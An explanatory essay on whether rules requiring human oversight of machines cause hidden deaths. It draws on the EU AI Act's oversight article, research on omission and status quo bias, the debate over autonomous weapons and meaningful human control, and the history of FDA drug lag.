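# Do demands for human oversight hide the deaths they cause? Omission bias, delayed automation and the case for caution

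## Human checks, actions and omissions

A human check is a requirement that a person approve, supervise, be able to stop, or carry out what a machine could do alone. For example, a doctor may have to sign off on a computer's reading of a scan, or a safety driver may have to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car. The usual reason for such rules is that machines make mistakes, some fatal, and a person may catch them. But people make mistakes too, and they are often slower. If a rule keeps a person in charge when a machine would be safer, and someone dies whom the machine would have saved, that death is a result of the rule. The dispute is over whether the people who write and defend such rules take these deaths into account, and whether they may reasonably give them less weight than deaths that machines cause.

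Critics of human checks say that the deaths these checks cause go largely unnoticed because people judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions and favour whatever is already in place. They compare the victims to patients who die while a regulator is still deciding whether to approve a drug. Defenders reply that extra caution about a new system makes sense when its harms would be irreversible or poorly understood, or when causing a death is morally worse than failing to prevent one. Both sides rely on a few concepts that are easy to confuse.

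### The forms of a human check

At least four different arrangements go by the name of human oversight, and they have different costs.

If a person must approve each action beforehand, every case waits for that person, including the cases in which the machine was right. With a power to stop, the machine acts by default while a person watches. This adds little delay, but it only helps if the watcher notices the error soon enough, and nobody can interrupt a manoeuvre that is over in a fraction of a second. Review afterwards lets the machine act freely and has a person examine the results later. That suits a refused loan, which a bank can still grant next week. It can't help someone who has already died, though it may save the next person. Finally, a rule can keep the machine switched off and have a person do the task. This gives up the full benefit of the machine if it performs better than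 the person, or avoids the full harm if it performs worse.

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, combines several of these in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a system can count as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under EU product-safety law, or because it serves a purpose in one of several sensitive areas, such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the European market are high-risk, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* mention autonomous vehicles as a possible example. None of the high-risk rules applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the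 Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as it stood in July 2026. Providers, the firms that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to decide in any situation not to use it, to override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The qualification about safety is sensible, because a car that stops in the fast lane is still in danger. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

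Most of this is a power to stop and overrule the system. Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In all other areas, the oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. So the best-known legal demand for human oversight does not require a person to approve every decision. It also does not cover weapons. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the clause that excludes from the Act any system that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

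A legally required check can also do very little. Under Article 14, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They question whether awareness is enough, because the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. They add that automation bias would be hard to prove in a given case, since for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was. An overseer who approves whatever appears on the screen adds delay and catches no errors. Article 14 has no equivalent provision for the opposite error, in which the overseer blocks a machine that was right.

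### What approval before action leaves out

Under the biometric rule, two people check a match that the system reports and may reject it if it is false. But if the system fails to recognise the person the police are looking for, it reports nothing, so nobody has a match to check. The general duty to monitor the system might reveal a pattern of misses, but no one examines each miss.

When a person must approve a machine's actions in advance, they usually see what the machine proposes to do, so the check guards against wrongful actions by the machine. If the default is to do nothing, no one reviews the cases in which nothing was done. Similarly, the stated purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to reduce risks that may emerge when someone uses the system, which doesn't cover deaths that occur because the system was off.

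Rule-makers could design human checks to catch wrongful inaction. A hospital, for example, could require a second reader for every scan that the software marks as clear. The failure to catch wrongful inaction comes from a particular design and default, and human checks need not have it.

People can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to allow a machine. Wrongful acceptance is allowing one that turns out to be harmful, and wrongful rejection is blocking or delaying one that would have helped.

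| | It would do harm | It would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | Wrongful acceptance: the machine harms someone | Correct acceptance |
| **Blocked or delayed** | Correct rejection | Wrongful rejection: someone goes without help that the machine would have given |

The table applies to decisions about a single action (whether to give this patient this dose) and about a whole system (whether to license the machine that chooses the doses). If the evidence stays the same, a stricter rule moves cases from the upper row to the lower one. Some of those cases were harmful and some were helpful, so wrongful acceptances fall and wrongful rejections rise. To reduce both, the checker needs better information or has to work faster. A policy of asymmetric caution, which demands more evidence before permitting a new system than before keeping the old one, deliberately risks more wrongful rejections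 to reduce wrongful acceptances.

### Identified and statistical victims

People notice deaths caused by a machine more than deaths a machine could have prevented. When a machine kills someone, there is a name, a time and probably a log file. When someone dies because a machine was off or awaiting human approval, the death certificate correctly gives a heart attack or a road accident as the cause, but doesn't record that the machine could have prevented the death.

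The economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying difference in a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives. He observed that the public will pour in money for an operation that would keep one six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but hardly anyone reacts to the news that, without a sales tax, hospitals will get worse and slightly more people will die. The girl is an identified victim, with a name and a story, while the hospital patients are statistical victims, whom others know only as part of a number. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2018) gives the real case of Jessica McClure, a child who was stuck in a well in Texas. People sent her family more than $700,000 for the rescue. The same sum could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive care.

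Sympathy for identified victims is distinct from the tendency to judge actions more harshly than omissions, though the two push in the same direction in most disputes about automation. The victims of a delayed machine are usually statistical, and critics of drug regulation call such victims the invisible graveyard. But a machine in use can also have statistical victims. If a slight flaw in a dosing program raises deaths on a ward from 20 in a thousand to 21, the program causes the extra deaths, but nobody can tell which patients would otherwise have lived. A wrongful rejection can also have a named victim, as when a family watches a parent die next to a machine that the rules forbade the hospital to switch on, and the relatives will talk to newspapers.

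### Omission bias and status quo bias

An inquiry that counted every death might still weigh some more heavily than others. The action–omission asymmetry means judging harm that one causes more severely than equal harm that one fails to prevent. Omission bias is the claim that this asymmetry is an error of judgement when nothing justifies it. That condition matters because someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die will accept that the asymmetry exists but deny that it is an error.

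Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it among economics students at Boston University and at Harvard's Kennedy School. In one problem, some students read that they had inherited a large sum and had to choose among four investments. Others read that much of their inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost next to nothing. Across the problems, students chose an option more often when it was already in place. To illustrate the size of the effect, Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated to an election between two candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly. If one were the incumbent, he would win by 59 per cent to 41. They meant this as a metaphor and did not claim to explain real elections.

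Their description of the bias, "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", covers two different things. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) pointed out that earlier studies could not separate the two, because keeping the existing state had always meant doing nothing. They therefore wrote stories in which keeping the existing state requires an action.

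In one story, Frank owns shares in Company B, and his investment manager asks whether he would object to a switch into Company A. He does not object, the switch goes ahead, and he ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept his shares. Henry owns shares in Company A and is asked about a switch into Company B. He objects, keeps his shares, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had switched. Frank's situation changed although he did nothing, while Henry had to act to keep his the same. Most of the students who ranked such stories expected Henry to feel worse. This fits the view that people feel worse about a bad outcome because they acted, rather than because their situation changed.

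Status quo bias and omission bias can be separated in the same way for a human check. Suppose a rule requires a nurse to approve each dose that an automatic pump selects. If the rule has no expiry date, keeping the nurse is both the existing arrangement and the option that requires no action, so an observer cannot tell which bias, if either, is keeping her there. If the rule instead lapses unless the hospital board votes to renew it, status quo bias favours renewal, while omission bias favours doing nothing, which would leave the pump to run alone. If support for the nurse collapsed once keeping her required a vote, reluctance to act would be the likelier explanation of the earlier support. Ritov and Baron discuss laws with expiry dates. They worry that such laws may be too biased against the existing arrangement, and suggest that requiring a decision either way would be more neutral.

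### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions about whether to intervene in emergencies. Left unchecked, it wrongly kills 10 people. If a person must approve each intervention, it wrongly kills 2, because the person catches the other 8 errors. But approval takes time, and 15 people whom the unchecked machine would have saved die because help or defence comes too late.

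| | No check | Check, 15 deaths from delay | Check, 5 deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrongly kills | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Help or defence comes too late | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| All deaths | 10 | 17 | 7 |

An inquiry into machine errors would find 2 deaths with the check and 10 without it, a reduction of four fifths. The full count is 17 deaths with the check and 10 without it, a net increase of seven.

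If the delay kills 5 people instead of 15, the inquiry still finds 2 deaths with the check against 10 without it, but the full count is 7 against 10, so the check saves three lives. The rule is the same, and the inquiry still misses the people who died of the delay, who are no easier to name. Showing that a human check has uncounted victims is therefore not enough to show that it does more harm than good. The check does more harm only if those victims number more than 8, which is how many people it saves from the machine.

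This is also the harder number to obtain. Investigators can find the 2 in incident reports. To find the 15 or the 5, they have to estimate what would have happened without the check, for instance by comparing similar places with and without it. If the plausible range is 5 to 15, they cannot say whether the check saves lives.

The totals also give every death equal weight, which some defenders of human checks would refuse to do. Suppose a death caused by the machine counts *w* times as much as a death from delay. In the version with 15 deaths from delay, the weighted total is 10*w* without the check and 2*w* + 15 with it, so the check is better whenever *w* is greater than 15/8 (just under 2). Giving killing a fairly modest extra moral weight would therefore be enough to justify the check. If delay caused 80 deaths, *w* would have to exceed 10.

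## The charge against human control of weapons

The machine in the worked example could be a weapon. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful executions, defined autonomous weapons as robotic systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Opponents of such weapons want a treaty that would permit them only under meaningful human control, meaning that people keep real and informed control over the use of force. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Heller finds little agreement on what this requires, but notes that most proposals follow three conditions from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against these weapons. The person in control must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have enough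 time to deliberate about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

Meeting these conditions takes time and attention, and critics think it will cost lives. Their charge has four premises:

1. In some military tasks, machines commit fewer wrongful killings than people do, or one day will.
2. A human check removes part of that gain.
3. The deaths that result count as much as the deaths that machines cause.
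4. People who demand the check leave these deaths out of account because they result from an omission and preserve the status quo.

In most of the evidence, the wrongful killings are mistakes, in which soldiers take civilians or their own comrades for the enemy.

The first three premises are a claim about numbers and values. The fourth is a claim that the opponents are biased, and either claim can be true without the other. If machines are worse than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, a campaigner who has never considered the people a machine might have spared is biased but still supports the right policy. Opponents may also know that the machines are better and still want them banned. Heller quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who hold that respect for human dignity is a reason to forbid autonomous weapons that no improvement in performance could override. They have considered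 the deaths and decided that dignity matters more, so calling them biased does not answer their argument.

The second premise does not follow from the first. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 20 people in a series of missions, and a machine on its own would wrongly kill 10. If clumsy interference by supervisors raises the machine's total to 14, supervision causes four more deaths, although the supervised machine still does better than the soldiers. If the supervisors instead catch enough errors to lower the total to 6, supervision saves four lives. The comparison between soldiers and the unsupervised machine is 20 to 10 in both cases, so it cannot show whether supervision saves lives or causes deaths.

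The diagnosis of omission bias fits war less well than it fits medicine. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is killed by a disease, but a civilian whom a tired soldier shoots by mistake is killed by an action, and often the victim's name and family are known and the military investigates. Nobody can see whether a machine would have held its fire. Omission bias could affect how the governments and campaigners who kept the machine out of use judge their responsibility for that omission, but it can't explain how they judge the shooting. Heller accuses his opponents of thinking too well of people, not of omission bias.

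### Soldiers as they are

The roboticist Ronald Arkin compares autonomous weapons with the way soldiers have actually behaved in war, a record he calls "dismal". By this standard, a machine only has to do less harm to civilians than soldiers do, and if it does, Arkin considers its use a moral requirement. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), list his six reasons for optimism. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and gather information where a frightened soldier would shoot first. Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes. It feels no hatred, fear or exhaustion. It doesn't disregard new information that contradicts prior expectations. It can combine information from more sources than people can, and faster. Finally, when it works alongside soldiers, it can report their crimes.

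Some of these advantages depend on what armies choose to build. A robot can wait under fire only if its owners are willing to lose it, and an army that paid a lot for one may program it to defend itself.

Trabucco and Heller are more cautious than Arkin about what machines will achieve, but they apply the same standard. They write that if machines came to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, a ban would mean preferring "more death to less death" because the killers were human. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. It also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

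Trabucco and Heller break the duty to distinguish into smaller tasks to find out whether humans or machines would comply better. In one scenario, a truck full of building supplies stands in an area where the enemy is active. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building materials and not ammunition. Current machines may manage some of these steps and fail at others, and so may a gunner who is listening to his commander while he aims.

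Their other scenario happened. Larry Lewis describes it in *Redefining Human Control*, a report for the American research organisation CNA (2018). In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, a mountainous Afghan province, saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

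A machine would not have been afraid or worn down by a week of attacks. But if it had learned to recognise women by their headscarves and rifles by their outline, it could have made the same two mistakes.

Heller assembles a much larger body of evidence about soldiers. He starts with an example that Human Rights Watch, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, uses to show what machines lack. A soldier comes upon children playing with toy guns, sees that their mother is frightened, and understands that the children are no threat. Heller grants that a person can get this right but asks how often one would. The soldier has to read the mother's expression, recognise the game, infer that the children are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently watched a friend die.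 He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions out of his decisions.

Some of his evidence concerns bias. American military cadets had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or an ordinary object such as a drill. They shot by mistake more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. In another experiment, students were more likely to think someone else was holding a gun when they held a gun themselves than when they held a ball. Experience seems to help little. In a realistic simulation, experienced naval officers made the same errors as trainees when judging how threatening approaching aircraft were. Their judgements depended heavily on the order in which information arrived, and they remembered best what supported their conclusions.

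Tired and frightened people do worse still. In a group of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. The stress of simulated combat impaired even elite US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs on cognitive tests more than alcohol or sedatives would have. High anxiety made experienced infantry 20 to 40 per cent less accurate with their weapons. Heat impairs map-reading and the sense of time, and noise makes people work faster and make more errors. Even without exhaustion or fear, a quarter of 2,000 American soldiers scored below the qualifying minimum of 23 hits out of 40 in a shooting test under conditions somewhat like combat.

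Heller doubts that armies could train soldiers to do better, and the US Army's own review supports him. The methods that reduce bias require people to stop, consider the opposite of what they are about to do, and consult others. There is rarely time for any of this in combat.

These findings make it hard to believe that a person at the trigger reliably protects civilians. They are weaker evidence for the first premise, because no machine took the same tests. Many of the studies were also done in laboratories or exercises, some with students or police officers, and error rates in a simulator are not the same as error rates in war.

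### Moving the check earlier

Heller argues against meaningful human control on the grounds that the supervisor of a weapon has most of the soldier's weaknesses and a few more. One is automation bias, which gets worse as machines improve, because people stop checking a system that is usually right. People also sometimes disregard a system when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* disregarded their combat system, which correctly showed that an approaching Iranian airliner was climbing, and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Supervisors also have trouble paying attention. They can watch constantly, which exhausts them, or wait until the weapon picks a target and then suddenly concentrate, which is when people tend to make mistakes. Neither method will work for a swarm of weapons that choose their targets together at high speed.

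In place of control, Heller recommends what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification. Before a battle, people select a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They do this when they are rested and have time to argue and test. But certification is also a human check, in which a person approves the weapon and the mission in advance instead of approving each shot. So even if Heller is right on every point, his argument counts against one form of human check and leaves another in place. Certification also has a weakness, since any error the certifiers overlook will be present in every copy of the weapon.

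Lewis comes to a similar recommendation from the history of recent wars. In 2009 the international force in Afghanistan began to plan more before operations. It used surveillance to learn the normal patterns of civilian life in an area, and it positioned snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. The number of civilians it killed and wounded fell over time. Lewis found no apparent harm to the missions and no increase in casualties among the troops. In this case people were checking other people's decisions, so the result does not carry over directly to machines. But it does show that a well-timed human check can save some lives without any recorded loss of others, which is a reason not to treat the second premise as a general law.

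Lewis also argues that diplomats should focus on how many people these weapons kill by mistake. He says they have concentrated instead on procedure, especially on whether a person makes the final decision to fire. He applies his standard as strictly to machines as to soldiers. He cites a 2015 study which found that early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were not at fault in any of the crashes. They obeyed the traffic rules but could not anticipate bad drivers. Similarly, a weapon could comply fully with the law of war and still kill civilians whom a more careful design would have spared, so Lewis treats legal compliance as necessary but insufficient. He suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water, and moving to harder settings as experience accumulates.

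### The replies to Heller

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Heller's article and later ran a symposium on it. Schwarz and Renic, who work on political theory and the ethics of war, accept that soldiers are flawed. They object that Heller compares them with an ideal machine, and so makes the same mistake he accuses his opponents of making. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than people "an article of faith".

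To show that machines will be able to tell real guns from fake ones, Heller cites PatScan, a commercial scanner that identifies weapons with almost 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic trace the figure to a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of how well machines would identify weapons on a battlefield. Suppose that the scanner is right 95 per cent of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, and that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed. It will flag 9 or 10 of them and about 50 of the 990 unarmed people, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. An error that leads to a bag search in a hotel could get an unarmed person killed on a battlefield.

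Schwarz and Renic also describe how people supervise such systems now. Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to find targets, still requires a person to approve each one. An operator can approve as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Heller would agree that this is a poor safeguard, but he would remove the person where the machine has been shown to perform well, while his critics would keep such machines from identifying and attacking people at all.

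The lawyer Marta Bo makes two objections to the first two premises. She argues that without statistics on how often soldiers make targeting errors, nobody can say that machines make fewer. She also argues that most armies are combining soldiers with machines, not planning to replace them, so the useful question is how the combination performs. She worries in particular that software that proposes many targets quickly will lead its users to approve too many.

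In his rejoinder in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller calls Bo's first point a legitimate concern, but he thinks the psychological studies indicate well enough how likely soldiers are to err. He answers the complaint that machines learn from poor data and that testing can't reproduce a battlefield by saying that the same is true of soldiers. A machine, he argues, can go through many more situations in training because it doesn't need to eat or sleep. Nor can any exercise make a soldier really fear for his life, though fear is one of the main causes of soldiers' mistakes. On human–machine teams, he says that people should stay involved if the machine is untrustworthy and stay out if it can be trusted. That is reasonable, but many machines will be reliable only in some conditions, and someone will have to notice when the conditions have changed.

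Heller also now takes a more modest position than the abstract of his original article, which called it "only a matter of time" until machines surpassed soldiers. He stresses that an autonomous weapon is permissible only where it obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. Machines may meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but in close combat in cities they may take decades or never meet it. The burden of proof always lies with the state that wants to use the weapon, and if machines turn out not to be better, Heller promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the proposed treaty. He claims that his view, unlike his opponents', has the advantage of being open to refutation. This is true for a particular weapon in a particular kind of mission, but the general prediction that machines will "one day" do better is much harder to refute because it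 has no deadline.

The burden of proof matters more than Heller acknowledges. Caution is asymmetric here, because a state has to produce evidence before it may use the new weapon but may go on sending soldiers without proving anything about them. If the weapon is better, some people will die while the state gathers its evidence, and Heller evidently thinks the evidence is worth having. He therefore disagrees with cautious supporters of human checks about how much evidence is enough and who should judge it. He has a more basic disagreement with those who would forbid the weapon whatever the evidence.

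### What can be counted

Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Trabucco and Heller cite him for a broader claim that he does not make, that misidentification caused nearly half of *all* civilian casualties in the war, which would include the Taliban's victims. Heller also cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers also misidentify one another. In the major combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties.

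These are large shares, but they are not error rates. Soldiers who killed 50 civilians they had mistaken for fighters may have made 500 decisions to shoot, or 50,000. The number of mistakes also does not show how many a machine would have avoided or what new ones it would have made.

Automated systems have been involved in individual disasters. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but a Patriot battery, an air-defence system designed to shoot down missiles and aircraft, was tracking them as unknown. The battery then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

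It is difficult to attribute this death to the software or the operator alone. The software made the wrong classification, and the operator, who was there to catch such errors, had not looked at the information that would have exposed it. Lewis also identifies several earlier opportunities to prevent the death. Planners could have set aside corridors for returning aircraft. The battery's crew could have compared its data with other sensors, or consulted a higher command that knew more about where the jets were. Requiring a person to take part in the decision did not prevent the death. In the *Vincennes* case, by contrast, the machine was correct and the crew was mistaken. Neither case is evidence of how often such errors happen.

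The closest Lewis's report comes to a proper comparison is between drones and manned aircraft, both of which people control. A study of American operations in Afghanistan found that drones caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft. This surprised many people, since drones carry high-resolution cameras and weapons that limit the damage around a target. Lewis attributes the difference to complicated chains of command and to information that did not reach the people who needed it. In one attack in 2010, image analysts had reported children in a convoy, but the ground force deciding whether to strike never heard about it, and 23 civilians were killed or wounded. Confidence in the drone's precision had also made its users careless about procedure. Lewis cautions that the result belongs to one period and one setting. Even so, it is a problem for anyone who infers,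 as Arkin does, that better sensors will mean fewer civilian deaths.

No equivalent figure exists for autonomous weapons and soldiers on similar missions, partly because armies give them different work. An automated battery that watches the sky meets few civilians, while an infantry patrol may spend all day among them, so a lower rate for the machine might only mean that it had an easier job. Often nobody outside the army knows whether a machine was acting autonomously. Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention, according to Heller, but someone normally supervises them. Mistaken killings enter the statistics only if someone later establishes who the dead were. Researchers also can't stage a real battle to compare how often machines and soldiers shoot the wrong people.

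Trabucco and Heller acknowledged in 2022 that a systematic comparison of machines and soldiers was "completely absent", and they proposed a way to make one. For each rule of war, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which each would do better. Lewis likewise asks governments to compare rates of mistaken attacks. He suggests that if the machines' rate proved lower, the legal duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians might favour using them.

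Even this research would test only the first premise. To learn whether a human check removes part of the gain, researchers would also have to study supervised machines on the same missions. Bo thinks armies are really building supervised machines, and these are the systems for which evidence is most needed. Researchers would also need a great many trials to learn anything about rare failures.

### The demand for a treaty

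Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Review Conference takes place in November 2026, but the two-year mandate for the talks contains no commitment to a binding treaty. Support for the campaigners is also weaker than it appears. Heller writes that at least seventy states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have answered the campaigners' call, but their response was a joint statement in October 2022, which noted that states disagree about what meaningful human control requires. Earlier that year, Trabucco and Heller had named both countries among the leading developers of autonomous weapons that refused to support a ban.

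Stop Killer Robots, a campaign backed by more than 200 organisations, wants to prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, and weapons that target people, even if a person controls them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, also wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that protecting civilians, and fighters who are wounded or have surrendered, requires legal judgements that depend on context and that humans must make. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot understand people's intentions or feel compassion, and that using them may leave nobody to hold responsible for a war crime.

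The three organisations only partly answer the point about lives lost through restriction. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch in effect deny the first premise, because if machines will always be worse than soldiers at recognising who is a threat, keeping them out of war loses no lives on that account. The appeal to compassion also denies it, since a merciful soldier may spare someone whom a machine would kill. Heller replies that mercy cannot prevent mistakes, because a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter does not know that there is a civilian to spare. The argument about responsibility concerns saving lives only indirectly, in that punishing war criminals may deter later crimes, but Heller points out that an honest mistake by a soldier leaves nobody to punish either. Stop Killer Robots objects that machines reduce people to "data points", which would still be true if the machines killed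 fewer civilians. In the passages that Heller and Trabucco quote, none of the three organisations estimates how many people would die because a better weapon was forbidden, or explains what should happen if the number turned out to be large.

Several scholars on the same side have been more direct. Amoroso and colleagues would keep the prohibition however well the machines performed. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who regards autonomous weapons as wrong in themselves, concedes that there would be a strong case for deploying them if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops. Heyns, who believed a machine could never do justice to the decision to kill, went further in his report to the United Nations. He wrote that there might be an obligation to use such weapons if it became technically possible to make them comply with the law of war better than people do.

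## Drug approval and the invisible graveyard

Nobody has counted the deaths that restrictions on weapons cause or prevent. Critics of drug regulation can come closer to a count, because companies test new drugs on patients and record who dies. If a drug lowers the death rate by a known amount and a regulator keeps it off the market for two years, a critic can try to estimate how many people died because of the delay. Critics of human oversight borrow this argument. Its strength depends on how good the estimates are and how closely human oversight resembles drug approval.

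### Drug lag and drug loss

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sedative and eventually reached more than 40 countries. In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application to sell it. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 news came from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it was withdrawn worldwide. It had harmed thousands of children in other countries but few in the United States, and the President gave Kelsey a medal.

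Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the law also made them prove that it worked. Greene and Podolsky (2012) credit it with laying the groundwork for the phased clinical trials that medicine still relies on. But its origins had little to do with thalidomide. Peltzman (1973) traces them to hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959, where a major theme was that companies were selling drugs of doubtful value at high prices. Critics have pointed out ever since that thalidomide was a safety problem and that Kelsey had stopped it under the old law. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes a recent article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the 1962 law the second and worse disaster.

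The amendments also reversed the default for drug applications. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay published around 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that under the earlier law an application succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected it. Since 1962 it has failed unless the FDA approves it. Officials once had to act to keep a drug off the market, but now they can block it by doing nothing. People who judge omissions more leniently than actions would therefore judge blocking a drug more leniently than before.

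The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell popularized the term "drug lag" for what followed. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, he and Lasagna compared the United States with Britain, where medical standards were similar. Of the 98 drugs introduced in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, 77 were on sale in Britain. A later comparison found that of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already available in Britain, on average more than five years earlier. The researchers found that the two countries differed only slightly in how many drugs left the market for safety reasons, and concluded that the delay had not protected Americans.

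That conclusion is a little hasty, because a country that delays approving a drug can learn from what happens to patients elsewhere. Americans escaped thalidomide because Germans had already taken it. But if every regulator had waited for another country's experience, there would have been no experience to learn from.

A lag can be measured only for drugs that eventually reach the market. Peltzman tried to estimate how many never did. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his method, which used trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He estimated 41 a year, compared with the 16 they actually introduced. Congress intended the law to keep out useless drugs, but the sales data did not suggest that the missing 25 were the useless ones. Drugs that the American Medical Association classed as ineffective had a slightly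 larger share of sales after 1962 than before, and new drugs as a group held on to their sales no better than they had earlier. Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) criticised Peltzman's work. The FDA's defenders attributed the fall in new drugs to a shortage of promising research leads, although the fall was steeper in the United States than elsewhere. Peltzman's use of sales as evidence of a drug's worth is harder to defend. A doctor can see whether a sleeping pill works, but cannot tell from their own patients that a heart drug lowers the yearly death rate from 10 per cent to 8. Large trials exist to detect differences of that size. Peltzman also expressed his result in money, so it does not show how many people died.

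### The regulator's incentives

Milton Friedman was the most famous economist to criticize the FDA. In *Free to Choose* (1980), he and his wife Rose asked readers to imagine being an official deciding whether to approve a new drug.

Suppose an official approves a new drug and it kills people. Doctors report the deaths, and each one can be traced to a prescription. Newspapers print the victims' stories, Congress holds a hearing, and the official has to explain why he approved the drug. If he instead asks for another trial and the drug turns out to be excellent, the patients who died in the meantime died of their disease. Their families did not know that an application was waiting, and their doctors told them, truthfully, that nothing more could be done. When the approval finally comes, the press reports it as an achievement. An official who worries about his career, or just about his agency's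 reputation, will ask for another trial.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count.

In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), which first appeared on his blog that August, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that if the FDA wrongly rejects a drug, the patients who die for lack of it are "buried in an invisible graveyard". *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021), an article on the FDA in the pandemic, credits him with the phrase and dates it to 2015. It is unclear whether anyone used it before him, but the idea is older. The Competitive Enterprise Institute had called the victims of drug lag "invisible" a quarter of a century earlier.

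Schmidt's description is less accurate now than when he gave it. People with AIDS knew what they were dying of and which drugs were under review, and in October 1988 they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency had already approved AZT, the first drug against the disease, in a record 107 days. In 2016 the Senate Homeland Security Committee held two hearings on giving terminally ill patients access to unapproved drugs, published as *Right to Try* (2016). But patients can organise only if they know they are ill, so people who don't know they will have a first heart attack next spring don't join a campaign for a heart drug.

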